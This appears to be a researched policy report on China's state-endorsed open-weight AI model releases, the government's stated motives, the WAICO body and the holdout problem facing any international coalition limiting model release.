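# China's state-backed open AI models and the prospects for international limits on release

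## Open-weight models, China's releases and the holdout problem

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Since early 2025, Chinese companies have published many of the strongest open-weight models, and the Chinese government endorses the practice in its plans and diplomacy. The leading American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet. Open release matters for any international agreement to limit dangerous AI, because a model published in one country is soon available in all the others, including those that chose to hold such models back.

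### What publishing weights means

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it responds to an input. Producing them takes enormous amounts of computing, but copying them requires only enough disk space. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and would fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Running such a model is harder. The China scholar Graham Webster (Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*) says the hardware to run the most capable ones at full capacity costs millions of dollars, so most users will rent them from a company that has the machines.

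The alternative is API access, in which users send requests over the internet and the weights stay on the provider's servers. A model available only in this way, through its developer or a partner, is a closed model. The provider can turn a customer away, add a filter, repair a fault or shut the service down. DeepSeek (2026), the Hangzhou startup, announced its V4 models in April and said that two older model names on its API would stop working on 24 July, but it has no way to disable the weights it has already published.

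Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot published the model's weights on 27 July. When Willison wrote about them that day, seven providers were already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models.

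Open-weight models are also not fully open source. The researcher Nathan Lambert, in *Open Language Models* (2026), reserves the term "open source" for releases that include the training data and code, such as the OLMo models he helped to build at the American institute Ai2. Few developers release that much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. So an outsider can alter a typical open-weight model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what it was trained on. Withholding the data does little to reduce the risk from dangerous capabilities, since the weights alone are enough to run the model and retrain it.

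Open-weight models come with different licences. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let people use, change, sell and redistribute a model with hardly any conditions, while custom licences add more. Moonshot's licence for K3, for example, requires any business that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Such terms can restrain companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but they do much less to restrain anyone else. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models although Meta's licence forbade it.

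Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models have "no undo button". A developer can delete its own copy from Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, but earlier downloads remain on machines in many jurisdictions, and nobody has a list of who holds them. The developer's safeguards are also easy to remove. Models learn to refuse certain requests through training that adjusts their weights, so anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away at little cost. Users sometimes do this by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose. People also make derivative models by further training or altering a published one, and these circulate separately, so they would remain if the original were withdrawn. The Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3*, a 2026 model from the Beijing company Z.ai, at one point showed 410,074 downloads in the previous month and 37 compressed versions.

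Any control over an open-weight model has to come before its weights are published. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a paid service in August 2026 and planned to hold the weights back for about two weeks while security partners tested it, because the model had turned out better at attacking software than the company expected. Once the weights were out, Z.ai would be unable to fix flaws in copies already downloaded.

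### The main Chinese releases

DeepSeek's R1 made China's open model releases famous in January 2025. It set off a fall in the chipmaker Nvidia's shares that was the largest one-day loss for a single company in American stock market history. A Stanford group counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations releasing powerful models openly by the end of that year (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond DeepSeek*).

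The models have grown quickly since. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was probably the largest open-weight model when it appeared in April 2026 (Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*), and Kimi K3 passed it three months later. GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max followed in August; the education company DeepLearning.AI covered them in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* (2026). The latest is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. Moonshot first offered it by app and API, and promised on its Kimi site to release the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release.

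The table gives each model's total and active parameter counts where both are known. Most of these models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a fraction of the parameters is active for each piece of text. The total count determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count determines how much computing each answer takes.

| Model (developer) | Weights published | Parameters, total (active) | Openness | Source |
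|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 20 January 2025 | 671 billion (37 billion) | MIT licence | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| Qwen3 family (Alibaba) | From 29 April 2025 | 0.6 to 235 billion (22 billion for the flagship) | Apache 2.0 licence | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro and V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 24 April 2026 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) and 284 billion (13 billion) | MIT licence | DeepSeek; Willison |
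| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | 753 billion (40 billion) | MIT licence | Lambert; *GLM-5.3* |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 27 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Custom licence | Willison |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion (95 billion) | Custom licence; text-only version | *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | After launch on 14 August 2026; planned delay of about two weeks | 753 billion (40 billion) | Custom licence | *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*; Lambert |
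| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 4 November 2026 | 2.8 trillion (about 104 billion) | Open weights, after release by app and API | TechNode |

Chinese firms adjust how much they release from one model to the next, and they have not become steadily more open. Alibaba kept its top "Max" models behind an API from January 2025 until Qwen3.8-Max, and the version it then published cannot take in images and handles shorter texts than the paid one. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 with the words "no regional limits", as the research firm SemiAnalysis notes, but two months later it attached conditions to GLM-5.3, including a security review for the very largest companies. The models these firms do release are strong. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) places K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026.

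### The holdout problem

A restraint coalition would be a group of states that agreed not to release, or not to build, models above some level of capability. A holdout is a state outside the coalition whose conduct can defeat the coalition's purpose.

A single state's release can defeat a limit that every other state observes. For example, ten states might each be able to train a model that finds and exploits flaws in power-grid software. Nine keep their promise to hold the weights on guarded servers, but the tenth publishes its weights. Criminal groups in any of the ten can then download the model, as can groups in an eleventh country that could never have trained it.

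A single holdout does more damage to limits on publishing model weights than to most other kinds of international cooperation. If ten states pollute equally and nine of them stop, pollution falls by 90 per cent. With model weights, one state's release makes the capability public even if the other nine withhold it. If *r*₁ to *r*₁₀ are the ten decisions, with 1 for publishing and 0 for withholding, the capability is public whenever max(*r*₁, …, *r*₁₀) = 1.

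The same arithmetic makes publication more likely as the group grows, even when every state is careful. If each of the ten states decides independently and has only a 5 per cent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With twenty states it is 64 per cent. The state that publishes need not be reckless or hostile, since it may have sincerely but wrongly judged the model safe.

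The example assumes that the tenth state can build the model as soon as the others can. If it needs another year, the coalition gains a year, which may help people repairing the power grid's software a good deal. But the holdout also gives the other nine less reason to withhold. Each loses sales and influence by withholding, and if the tenth is going to publish regardless, that sacrifice achieves a delay at best. Some will leave or never join, so a holdout can weaken the coalition before it has released anything.

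Something similar already happens between companies, where, as Özcan and colleagues observe, one developer can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using the models that are best at exploiting software flaws, whereas Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.3 openly after its two weeks of testing. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent at finding vulnerabilities, slightly above the 83.8 per cent of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. On a test of exploiting them, it scored only 54.4 per cent, compared with 78.0 per cent for Mythos 5. Going by those scores, the release weakened the American companies' control over access to the first skill but left much of their control over the second in place.

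Between states, the holdout problem is still hypothetical, because there is no coalition yet for China to hold out from. Özcan and colleagues found no international consensus on open-weight models in July 2025. The declaration from that year's Paris summit, which has 64 signatories, endorsed open-source AI for the public. China and the United States set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents in September 2026, but these fall far short of an agreement on release. The United States also promotes open models, and in the summer of 2026 it debated a ban on them and decided against it, as Mozilla records. American companies including OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon have published weights too.

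### Who decides, what Beijing gains and what it would accept

Whether such a coalition could bring China in depends on three separate questions. The first is who in China decides whether to release a model's weights. Companies make the day-to-day decisions. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund and seems to have had little or no direct state support before it became famous. But Webster is surely right that the government could stop a release, by legal means or otherwise. He infers that officials did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. That is the natural reading, though officials would also let a model through if they had not yet looked at it closely.

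The state's role became more formal on 16 October 2026, when the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. The draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but exempts API access, which does not give customers the weights. Open-source exports would need a licence under a simplified procedure, and technology that is already public would be exempt. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers that same day, before the rules were final. An account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV soon announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had clearance to continue operating abroad (Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro less than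 three weeks after the registration duty began, so the new system has not so far ended open release.

Beijing and the companies benefit from open releases in different ways. A startup that gives its model away gets attention, which helps it find investors and staff, and others can run the model for users it lacks the chips to serve. The state's possible benefits are more diffuse. Webster lists goodwill towards China, customers for Chinese cloud providers and pressure on the high prices of American rivals. In *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua presents the releases as a service to poorer countries. Beijing might give up some openness with little loss if most of the benefit is commercial and stays with the firms, but it would have more to lose if openness earns China lasting influence abroad.

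That affects what Beijing would accept in exchange for limits. A government can bargain only with what it controls, and it will want at least as much in return as it thinks it is giving up. It may also decide for its own reasons to keep a particular model's weights at home, in which case other countries would not have to offer it anything.

Observers offer three competing explanations for China's open releases. The first is that open release is a national strategy rooted in China's lasting interests and institutions, which would make the country a structural holdout, unlikely to change course with a new leader or business plan. The second is that it is a tactic of companies short of chips and customers, which will drop it once closed models earn them more. The third is that Beijing permits it for as long as it judges the models safe for China. The releases since January 2025 are compatible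 with all three. A better test would be what happens when a leading company could earn more by closing its best model, or when the security authorities become alarmed about a model that is about to be released.

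## The Chinese government's case for open AI

China's leaders describe open AI as a public good that China can share with states that could never afford to build it. They also expect it to help China's own industries adopt AI faster. Their usual phrase, "open source and openness", dates from 2017, when Chinese companies had no powerful language models to release. They tend to pair it with a call for security and control, and they have not settled how to balance these with openness.

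### The planning documents

The Chinese government's statements on open AI carry different levels of commitment depending on the document they appear in. A five-year plan covers the whole economy, and ministries, provinces and cities then write their own programmes to carry it out. The State Council, China's cabinet, also issues plans and "opinions" on single subjects, which direct the same bodies. Initiatives China announces at international conferences are non-binding proposals to other governments.

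The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). It also aimed for the core AI industry to reach 400 billion yuan by 2025, as the China researcher Matt Sheehan notes in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026). The plan made openness a general principle but set no such target for it. Webster traces today's wording to this plan, but points out that its drafters were thinking of shared software and of technical advances spreading between industries. They could not have had open-weight language models in mind, because Google's researchers had published the design behind those models only a few days before. The official phrase has stayed the same for nine years, but its meaning has changed a good deal. It now covers companies giving away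 their main product, the weights of their best models, as well as tools such as software libraries.

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) traced the theme through later documents. In the 14th Five-Year Plan (2021–2025), the government encouraged open-source communities, better governance of them, and wider sharing of software, hardware designs, datasets and application services. Jin and colleagues regard this as more than symbolic because five-year plans steer public investment and the work of local governments. That is true of the plans in general, but encouragement leaves companies free to keep their code private, and a mention in the plan does not show how much any ministry or province later spent.

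China began promoting open-source AI abroad in 2023 with Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, which had a single line encouraging it. The initiative, which China (2025) later submitted to a United Nations panel on science and technology, gives development and security equal weight. The World AI Conference in Shanghai adopted the Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025. The plan's text, given in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by calling AI an "international public good". Jin and colleagues found that it emphasises open-source collaboration across borders, shared AI resources and lower barriers to using the technology. China Daily reported that Premier Li Qiang told the conference China was willing to work with other countries on open-source software and hardware. The plan is an appeal to "all parties", so it does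 not bind any particular government or company.

In its "AI Plus" opinions a month later, the State Council set out a plan to spread AI into everyday use in China's own economy and called for "a thriving open-source ecosystem". Chinese ministries and local governments have to act on such opinions, so the opinions have more force at home than the Action Plan. But officials could promote such an ecosystem in many ways without asking any company to release a model.

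The 15th Five-Year Plan began in 2026. In his speech that July, Xi mentioned the plan in the same passage as AI Plus and said that it offered "immense opportunities for the international community". Sheehan reads this as an appeal to foreign business. Xi did not connect the plan with open source. Across all these documents, the government encourages open release, which makes it respectable, but leaves the decision to the developer.

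### Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026

Xi gave the opening address at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, the first time he had attended in person. Sheehan considers the speech Xi's most detailed discussion of AI so far. In the official English version, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), Xi offered four "observations" on how the world should develop AI.

Xi first urged countries to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". That was his only mention of open source. He spoke of "openness" elsewhere, but Sheehan warns that Chinese officials also use that word for trade and investment, so it is poor evidence of a policy on model weights.

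Xi's second observation was about security. He said AI must be "secure and controllable" and always under human control, and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. His other two observations dealt with cultural diversity and the role of the United Nations. He returned to control near the end, when he quoted an old saying, "A man of wisdom adapts to changes; a man of knowledge acts by circumstances", and said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

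Some observers took Xi's line on open source as a promise that Beijing would keep allowing open releases whatever the risk. Webster thinks they read too much into it, because Xi gave security the same emphasis and did not say how to balance the two. Sheehan had expected a stronger endorsement if Beijing were fully committed, since open models are its best selling point with the countries Xi was addressing. He also takes the old saying as a hint that policy may change with the technology, though he admits he may be over-reading it. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' reactions to the conference, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says she believes Beijing is not ready to give up open source, but she expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. The cautious readings fit the text better, because Xi gave open source only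 one sentence, which closely resembled the line in his 2023 initiative.

How much the rest of the speech threatens open release depends on what Xi meant by control. Sheehan explains that in the 2010s officials used "controllable" loosely to mean the state's hold over the technology the country relied on. Since the early 2020s they have also used it to mean human control over AI itself. Chatham House argues that human control in China effectively means control by key Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, notes that Xi was not previously known to have spoken of losing control of AI in particular. She finds it unclear whether China's leaders share AI safety researchers' worry that a system might pursue goals its makers never intended.

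Each of these concerns would lead to a different policy. A government afraid of AI systems escaping human control would want to test the strongest models before anyone published them. If it feared losing technology to rivals, it would restrict exports, even of safe models. If it worried mostly about what its citizens read, it would concentrate on services inside China and might not mind what foreigners did with the weights. There is some evidence of this last concern. According to Sheehan, China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with "content risks", with smaller parts on data, cybersecurity and tampering with models.

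Chinese leaders nonetheless now pay more attention to safety. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group recalls in the same forum that they used to leave safety to the end of their remarks on AI or mention it only briefly. She thinks they saw risks from the underlying models as distant while Chinese models lagged behind American ones, and that the success of Chinese developers is making Beijing more cautious.

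### The stated motives

Chinese officials give the most prominence to helping poorer countries. Xi spoke of the need to "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI". Sheehan sees a parallel with China's own national story, in which the country missed the industrial revolution and suffered a century of humiliation as a result. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) applies the same idea to model weights, arguing that closed development creates an oligopoly in which a few companies and nations keep the benefits of AI, and that open models break it. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) makes the practical argument that a developer can start from a strong model without paying to train one. For instance, a ministry in a small country could adapt a Chinese model to a local language and run it on its own servers, if it could pay for the hardware.

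The official case acknowledges some dangers. In *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026), an opinion piece in the state-run China Daily, Evan Freidin concedes that open weights carry risks of misuse but presents them as a workable alternative to AI monopolies. He does not explain how a poor country would protect itself if someone misused a model that nobody could withdraw.

Xi's specific promises to developing countries were modest. Over five years China is to provide 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars, set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system called MAZU. If China spread the training places evenly over 130 developing countries, each would get about eight a year. None of the promises concerns open weights, so China could keep them all even if its companies stopped releasing their models'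 weights.

A second motive is opposition to what officials call technological blockades. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. In his 2023 initiative, Xi criticised unnamed countries for "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". State media now insist that China "does not pursue technological blockades" (Zheng, 2026, *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*). Open weights support this argument better than cheap API access would, because no foreign government can cut off a model that a user has already downloaded.

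Jin and colleagues looked for signs that American restrictions had pushed Chinese developers towards open models. They counted "forks", the copies programmers make of someone else's code to work on it, for projects related to language models. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference was largest when the announcements concerned advanced chips. This is consistent with the government's argument that outside pressure makes openness more valuable. But the rise amounts to about one extra copy a week for every seven Chinese projects, and other events in the same weeks could have contributed to it.

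Beijing's stand against blockades is also selective. Its draft export controls of October 2026 would let it decide which AI technologies leave the country. When Xi addressed the Politburo, the Party's leading body, in 2025, he stressed self-reliance and the importance of achieving superiority in AI, according to the editors' summary in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). A country can pursue superiority and still share its models, particularly if sharing helps it compete, but Xi's priorities make it hard to accept that generosity is China's main reason for sharing them.

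The government also wants open models to speed up adoption at home, a less lofty motive but perhaps a more dependable one. People's Daily gives the example of BOE, a maker of display panels, which built its own industrial model on top of Chinese open-source ones. On a BOE production line, an AI system spots microscopic defects, plans the repairs and coordinates the equipment that carries them out. Open weights let a manufacturer combine a general model with its own production data without sending that data to an outside company. This fits Xi's wish to upgrade traditional industries, which Sheehan calls an essential part of China's plans for AI.

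However, the domestic benefit does not strictly require publishing the weights worldwide. Developers could give Chinese manufacturers private copies under contract, which the manufacturers could adapt in much the same way. This would be more cumbersome, and small firms and independent programmers would probably lose out. Still, a government that cared only about its own factories could accept limits on foreign release more easily than one that had promised the models to the world.

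China also wants a larger role in setting international rules. Xi called for a consensus-based global framework "at an early date" and for countries to align their technical standards. Chatham House argues that Beijing's bid to lead would gain little support without models that people abroad want to use. Outside experts also point to commercial aims, which officials state less bluntly. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University told Zheng that China hopes to create overseas markets for its technology. Schaefer sees a rare chance for China to make other countries dependent on its "stack", the chips, cloud services and software needed to run AI. If she is right, openness offers poorer countries freedom from American companies but makes them reliant on Chinese ones. An open model limits that reliance somewhat, since users can keep their copy even if relations worsen.

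### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Beijing's most concrete step on rules is a new international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported that Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO is based. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first to approve the agreement and that preparations for full operation were still under way.

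Chatham House describes all of the first 29 members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as countries of the Global South, a loose term for the developing world. It names Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia, South Africa, Senegal and Pakistan, but its count also includes Russia, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Serbia and Belarus. The United States and its main Western allies stayed out. Many of them have joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on AI supply chains. Its signatories include Japan, Britain, Australia and India. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told reporters that WAICO could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, PBS reported.

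The agreement defines WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. WAICO aims to promote cooperation and global governance and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The RCC, a regional communications body that includes six of WAICO's founding members, lists the main functions more specifically in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). They include harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together and "supporting an open-source ecosystem".

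Those are the tasks of a forum for coordination. Neither the ministry nor the RCC mentions a power to inspect laboratories, license models or punish members. Neither describes a duty to publish weights, so a member could presumably support open source in general and still withhold a dangerous model. A statement issued at the conference left similar room to withhold models. According to Xinhua, it described open source as a vital pathway to inclusive AI but called for "responsible" efforts to build an open ecosystem.

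China has been careful to present WAICO as supporting the United Nations. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He said that such an important technology could not be left to "a handful of countries or a handful of companies". His argument supports giving more states a voice, which they might use to ask for limits on release as easily as for more openness.

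Schaefer is not convinced that WAICO will matter much and wants to see a broader range of members first. She notes that China's earlier organisations for governing technology have not been especially successful, although she finds this offer more attractive than most. For now, WAICO gives Beijing a friendly audience and a place to promote its standards. Any later attempt to limit open release would also have to deal with 38 governments whose founding agreement, according to the RCC, favours open source.

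### Controls at home and money for openness

The Chinese government promotes open models to the world while controlling what people in China can read and write online. Webster observes that its rules for generative AI services are unusually well developed, especially on political censorship and monitoring. Users have to pass several layers of identity checks to get online and reach a large audience. Developers also train some political censorship into the models before release, so foreign users who download the weights get it too. They can try to train it out, but people in China who use the hosted version cannot.

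Webster thinks these controls help explain why Beijing can tolerate openness. Officials are confident that they can trace anyone who tries to use AI to organise dissent, because that person would still have to use platforms they monitor. In practice, open weights and censorship coexist comfortably, but the censorship makes the official language of sharing and mutual learning less convincing.

The government answers that every state should govern its own technology. It made the same argument about the internet in 2014, when it founded the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen and began to promote "internet sovereignty", each state's right to control its domestic internet. Sheehan recounts that the organisers pushed a draft declaration under foreign guests' hotel doors in the middle of the night and told them that anyone who didn't object by morning would be taken to agree. The guests protested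 and the organisers dropped it. The Shanghai conference, loosely modelled on the one in Wuzhen, has gone far more smoothly.

Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts that Beijing would respect technological sovereignty where its own political interests were at stake. She gives the example of Taiwan, which is developing a language model based on its own government data, traditional Chinese characters and the languages of its ethnic minorities. Xi praised this kind of local adaptation in general terms, but Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's project.

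The official case also includes few funding commitments. Xi's speech had one sentence on open source, and he gave no budget, deadline or responsible agency for it. Sheehan suspects that China will follow through less on even its promises to developing countries than it did on the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of building infrastructure abroad, because its economy has slowed and government revenue has shrunk. People's Daily assures readers that companies can publish their models and still make money from cloud services, AI agents and customisation. That suggests the government expects openness to pay for itself, though it doesn't show whether state money reached the developers by other routes.

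An endorsement from Xi has practical value even without a budget attached. Sheehan explains that people throughout the Chinese system quote the leader's words when they apply for grants or argue over regulation. A developer who wants to publish a model can cite the speech's sentence on open source, while a security official who wants to stop the release can cite its sentence on loss of control.

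## The view that openness is a durable national strategy

On this view, China's open releases serve needs that would outlast any leader or company. China came late to software and has long depended on foreign products. It also has a vast manufacturing industry that could use cheap, adaptable AI, and it cannot freely buy the best chips. If these conditions keep Chinese models open, China's resistance to limits on release is structural, and persuading one official or firm would change little.

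Luong (2026) makes the fullest case for this view in *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The paper does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. Luong traces Beijing's interest in open technology to the early 2000s, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences used government money to launch Red Flag Linux as a replacement for Microsoft Windows. In June 2020, Chinese technology companies and state-affiliated bodies founded the OpenAtom Foundation to promote open-source projects. Huawei contributed to OpenHarmony, an open operating system meant to displace Google's Android. Each time, China relied on a product that a foreign company controlled, and shared code offered a way to catch up that the company could not cut off.

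Red Flag Linux and OpenAtom both came before the American chip controls of October 2022, so China's interest in open technology cannot be just a reaction to them. But these projects mostly helped China stop depending on foreign software. Giving the world one of its most valuable products is a bigger step, and Luong tries to explain with the two loops why it might benefit China.

### The digital loop

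In the digital loop, a company publishes a model, other developers adapt it and publish their versions, and these attract more users and developers. Luong's best example is Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, a small model that can interpret images and video. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained it further to caption videos and published the result as Tarsier2-Recap-7b. In late 2025, ByteDance's version was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, and Alibaba's original was fifth.

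Because Alibaba published its model, ByteDance could build on a competitor's work without negotiating a contract. ByteDance saved the cost of training a general model from scratch, and Alibaba's model gained a popular use that Alibaba did not have to develop. A third company that needs captions, perhaps to label clips for training a video generator, can now start from ByteDance's version.

DeepSeek also built on Alibaba's work, using distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) to pass some of R1's reasoning ability to a smaller Qwen model. DeepSeek says the resulting model outperforms OpenAI's o1-mini. Luong adds that a popular open model helps a new company attract staff, investors and customers, which in turn draws in more developers.

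Some evidence suggests that outside developers improve the models. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official American and Chinese releases with 1,792 models that other people had derived from them, using scores from a public leaderboard between April 2023 and March 2025. In every size class, the best derivative models repeatedly matched or beat the official ones. Some of that was probably tuning to the tests or luck, since the best of so many attempts will tend to score well. The advantage was largest for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and shrank as models grew.

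The digital loop gives China a good reason to publish small models, but a much weaker one to publish a model the size of Kimi K3. If a restraint coalition's agreement on dangerous models limited only the most capable ones, most of the loop could continue.

The loop also works for American open models. In one of Jin and colleagues' comparisons, an American Llama model with 8 billion parameters had 287 derivatives, while a Qwen model of similar size had 33. In another, between two smaller models, Qwen led by 207 to 55. China's advantage therefore depends partly on American companies keeping their models closed. Luong reports that Meta, which makes Llama, was moving toward closed models by late 2025, partly because it feared that Chinese developers were using its open models to catch up.

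### The physical loop

The physical loop runs through factories, warehouses and robots. Luong describes a factory in Guangdong where high-definition cameras on a 5G network film the production line and an AI system uses the footage to improve quality inspection. The factory has cut its equipment repair rate by 20 per cent and saves more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year.

An engineer can turn this into a loop by further training a small vision model on images from the production line. The model then inspects new products while the cameras keep recording. The engineer uses the new images, including those of defects the model missed, to train a better version, which the factory can trust with harder inspections. Luong points out that such a model can run on modest hardware in the factory. Each round costs little and needs none of the advanced chips that the United States restricts.

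Open models let a manufacturer with little money or expertise start with something that already works. In robotics, for example, a team at Shanghai AI Lab adapted Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to build InternVLA-M1, which controls robots. If such robots spread through Chinese industry, they will produce records of how real objects move and break, which nobody can collect from the internet. Luong thinks these records could give China a lasting advantage as developers run out of good public text to train on, and that American export controls do almost nothing to prevent this.

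The physical loop is plausible, but there is less evidence for it. Luong does not say which model the Guangdong factory uses or whether any of its data reached a model developer. If the data stays in the factory, it improves the factory's inspections but not Alibaba's next model. Chinese developers have complained about this kind of problem. Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, wrote in April 2025 that the country's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered". China's data security law also limits the sharing of personal data between companies. Beijing has tried to help by creating a national data agency and letting companies count data as an asset on their balance sheets, but seeing data as an asset may also make companies less willing to share it.

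The physical loop also does not depend on foreign users. A factory in Guangdong benefits from someone in Brazil downloading the model only if that person publishes an improvement the factory can use. So the case for worldwide release rests mainly on the digital loop and the effects of American restrictions.

### How American restrictions could reinforce openness

Luong names the shortage of computing power as one reason Beijing favoured an open approach. The shortage matters for serving users as well as for training. A company trains a model once, but it needs more chips as it gains customers. Suppose a Chinese developer has enough chips for 2 million users and 10 million want its model. If it keeps the model closed, it must turn 8 million away. If it publishes the weights, hosting companies abroad can serve those 8 million using American chips that the developer is not allowed to buy. The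 developer earns little from these users, but they build their products on its model rather than a rival's.

By this reasoning, tighter chip controls make publishing more attractive, but only up to a limit, because a company with too few chips cannot train a model worth publishing. Sun (2026) recognises the same limit in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, in a related argument about how the controls tie Chinese firms to the state, and judged in May 2026 that China had not reached it.

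Jin and colleagues tried to measure how American containment affected programmers. They chose four dates: 9 August 2022, when the CHIPS and Science Act funded American chipmaking, and 7 October 2022, 17 October 2023 and 2 December 2024, when the United States imposed or tightened export controls. They compared the forks, or working copies, made on the code-sharing site GitHub in the weeks around each date with those made in the week before. They also counted forks of projects unrelated to language models, to check that they were not just seeing a general rise in Chinese programming.

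For language-model projects, the Chinese series rose about twelve times as much as the American one. But Jin and colleagues had to guess programmers' locations from the time of day, assigning every fork made before 18:00 to China and every later one to the United States. If those hours are in Universal Time, which GitHub uses, the period assigned to China also includes the European working day and the morning on the American East Coast.

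The Chinese series covers 18 hours of the day and the American series covers the other six. If programmers made forks evenly around the clock, a worldwide surge would look three times as large in the Chinese series as in the American one. The actual gap was much wider, so this division probably does not explain all of it. Still, some of the apparently Chinese response must have come from other countries.

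A more basic problem is that forks show what programmers copy, while this view is about what companies publish and what the government allows. A programmer in Shanghai who copies an American project for fear of losing access to it adds to the Chinese total, even though no Chinese company has released anything. Jin and colleagues also found that, after October 2022, China's output of research on running AI with less computing grew relative to America's, but they compared numbers of papers, and China's AI research was growing quickly anyway. Their results fit the containment argument, as they say, but do not show that containment caused China's open releases.

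### The June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos

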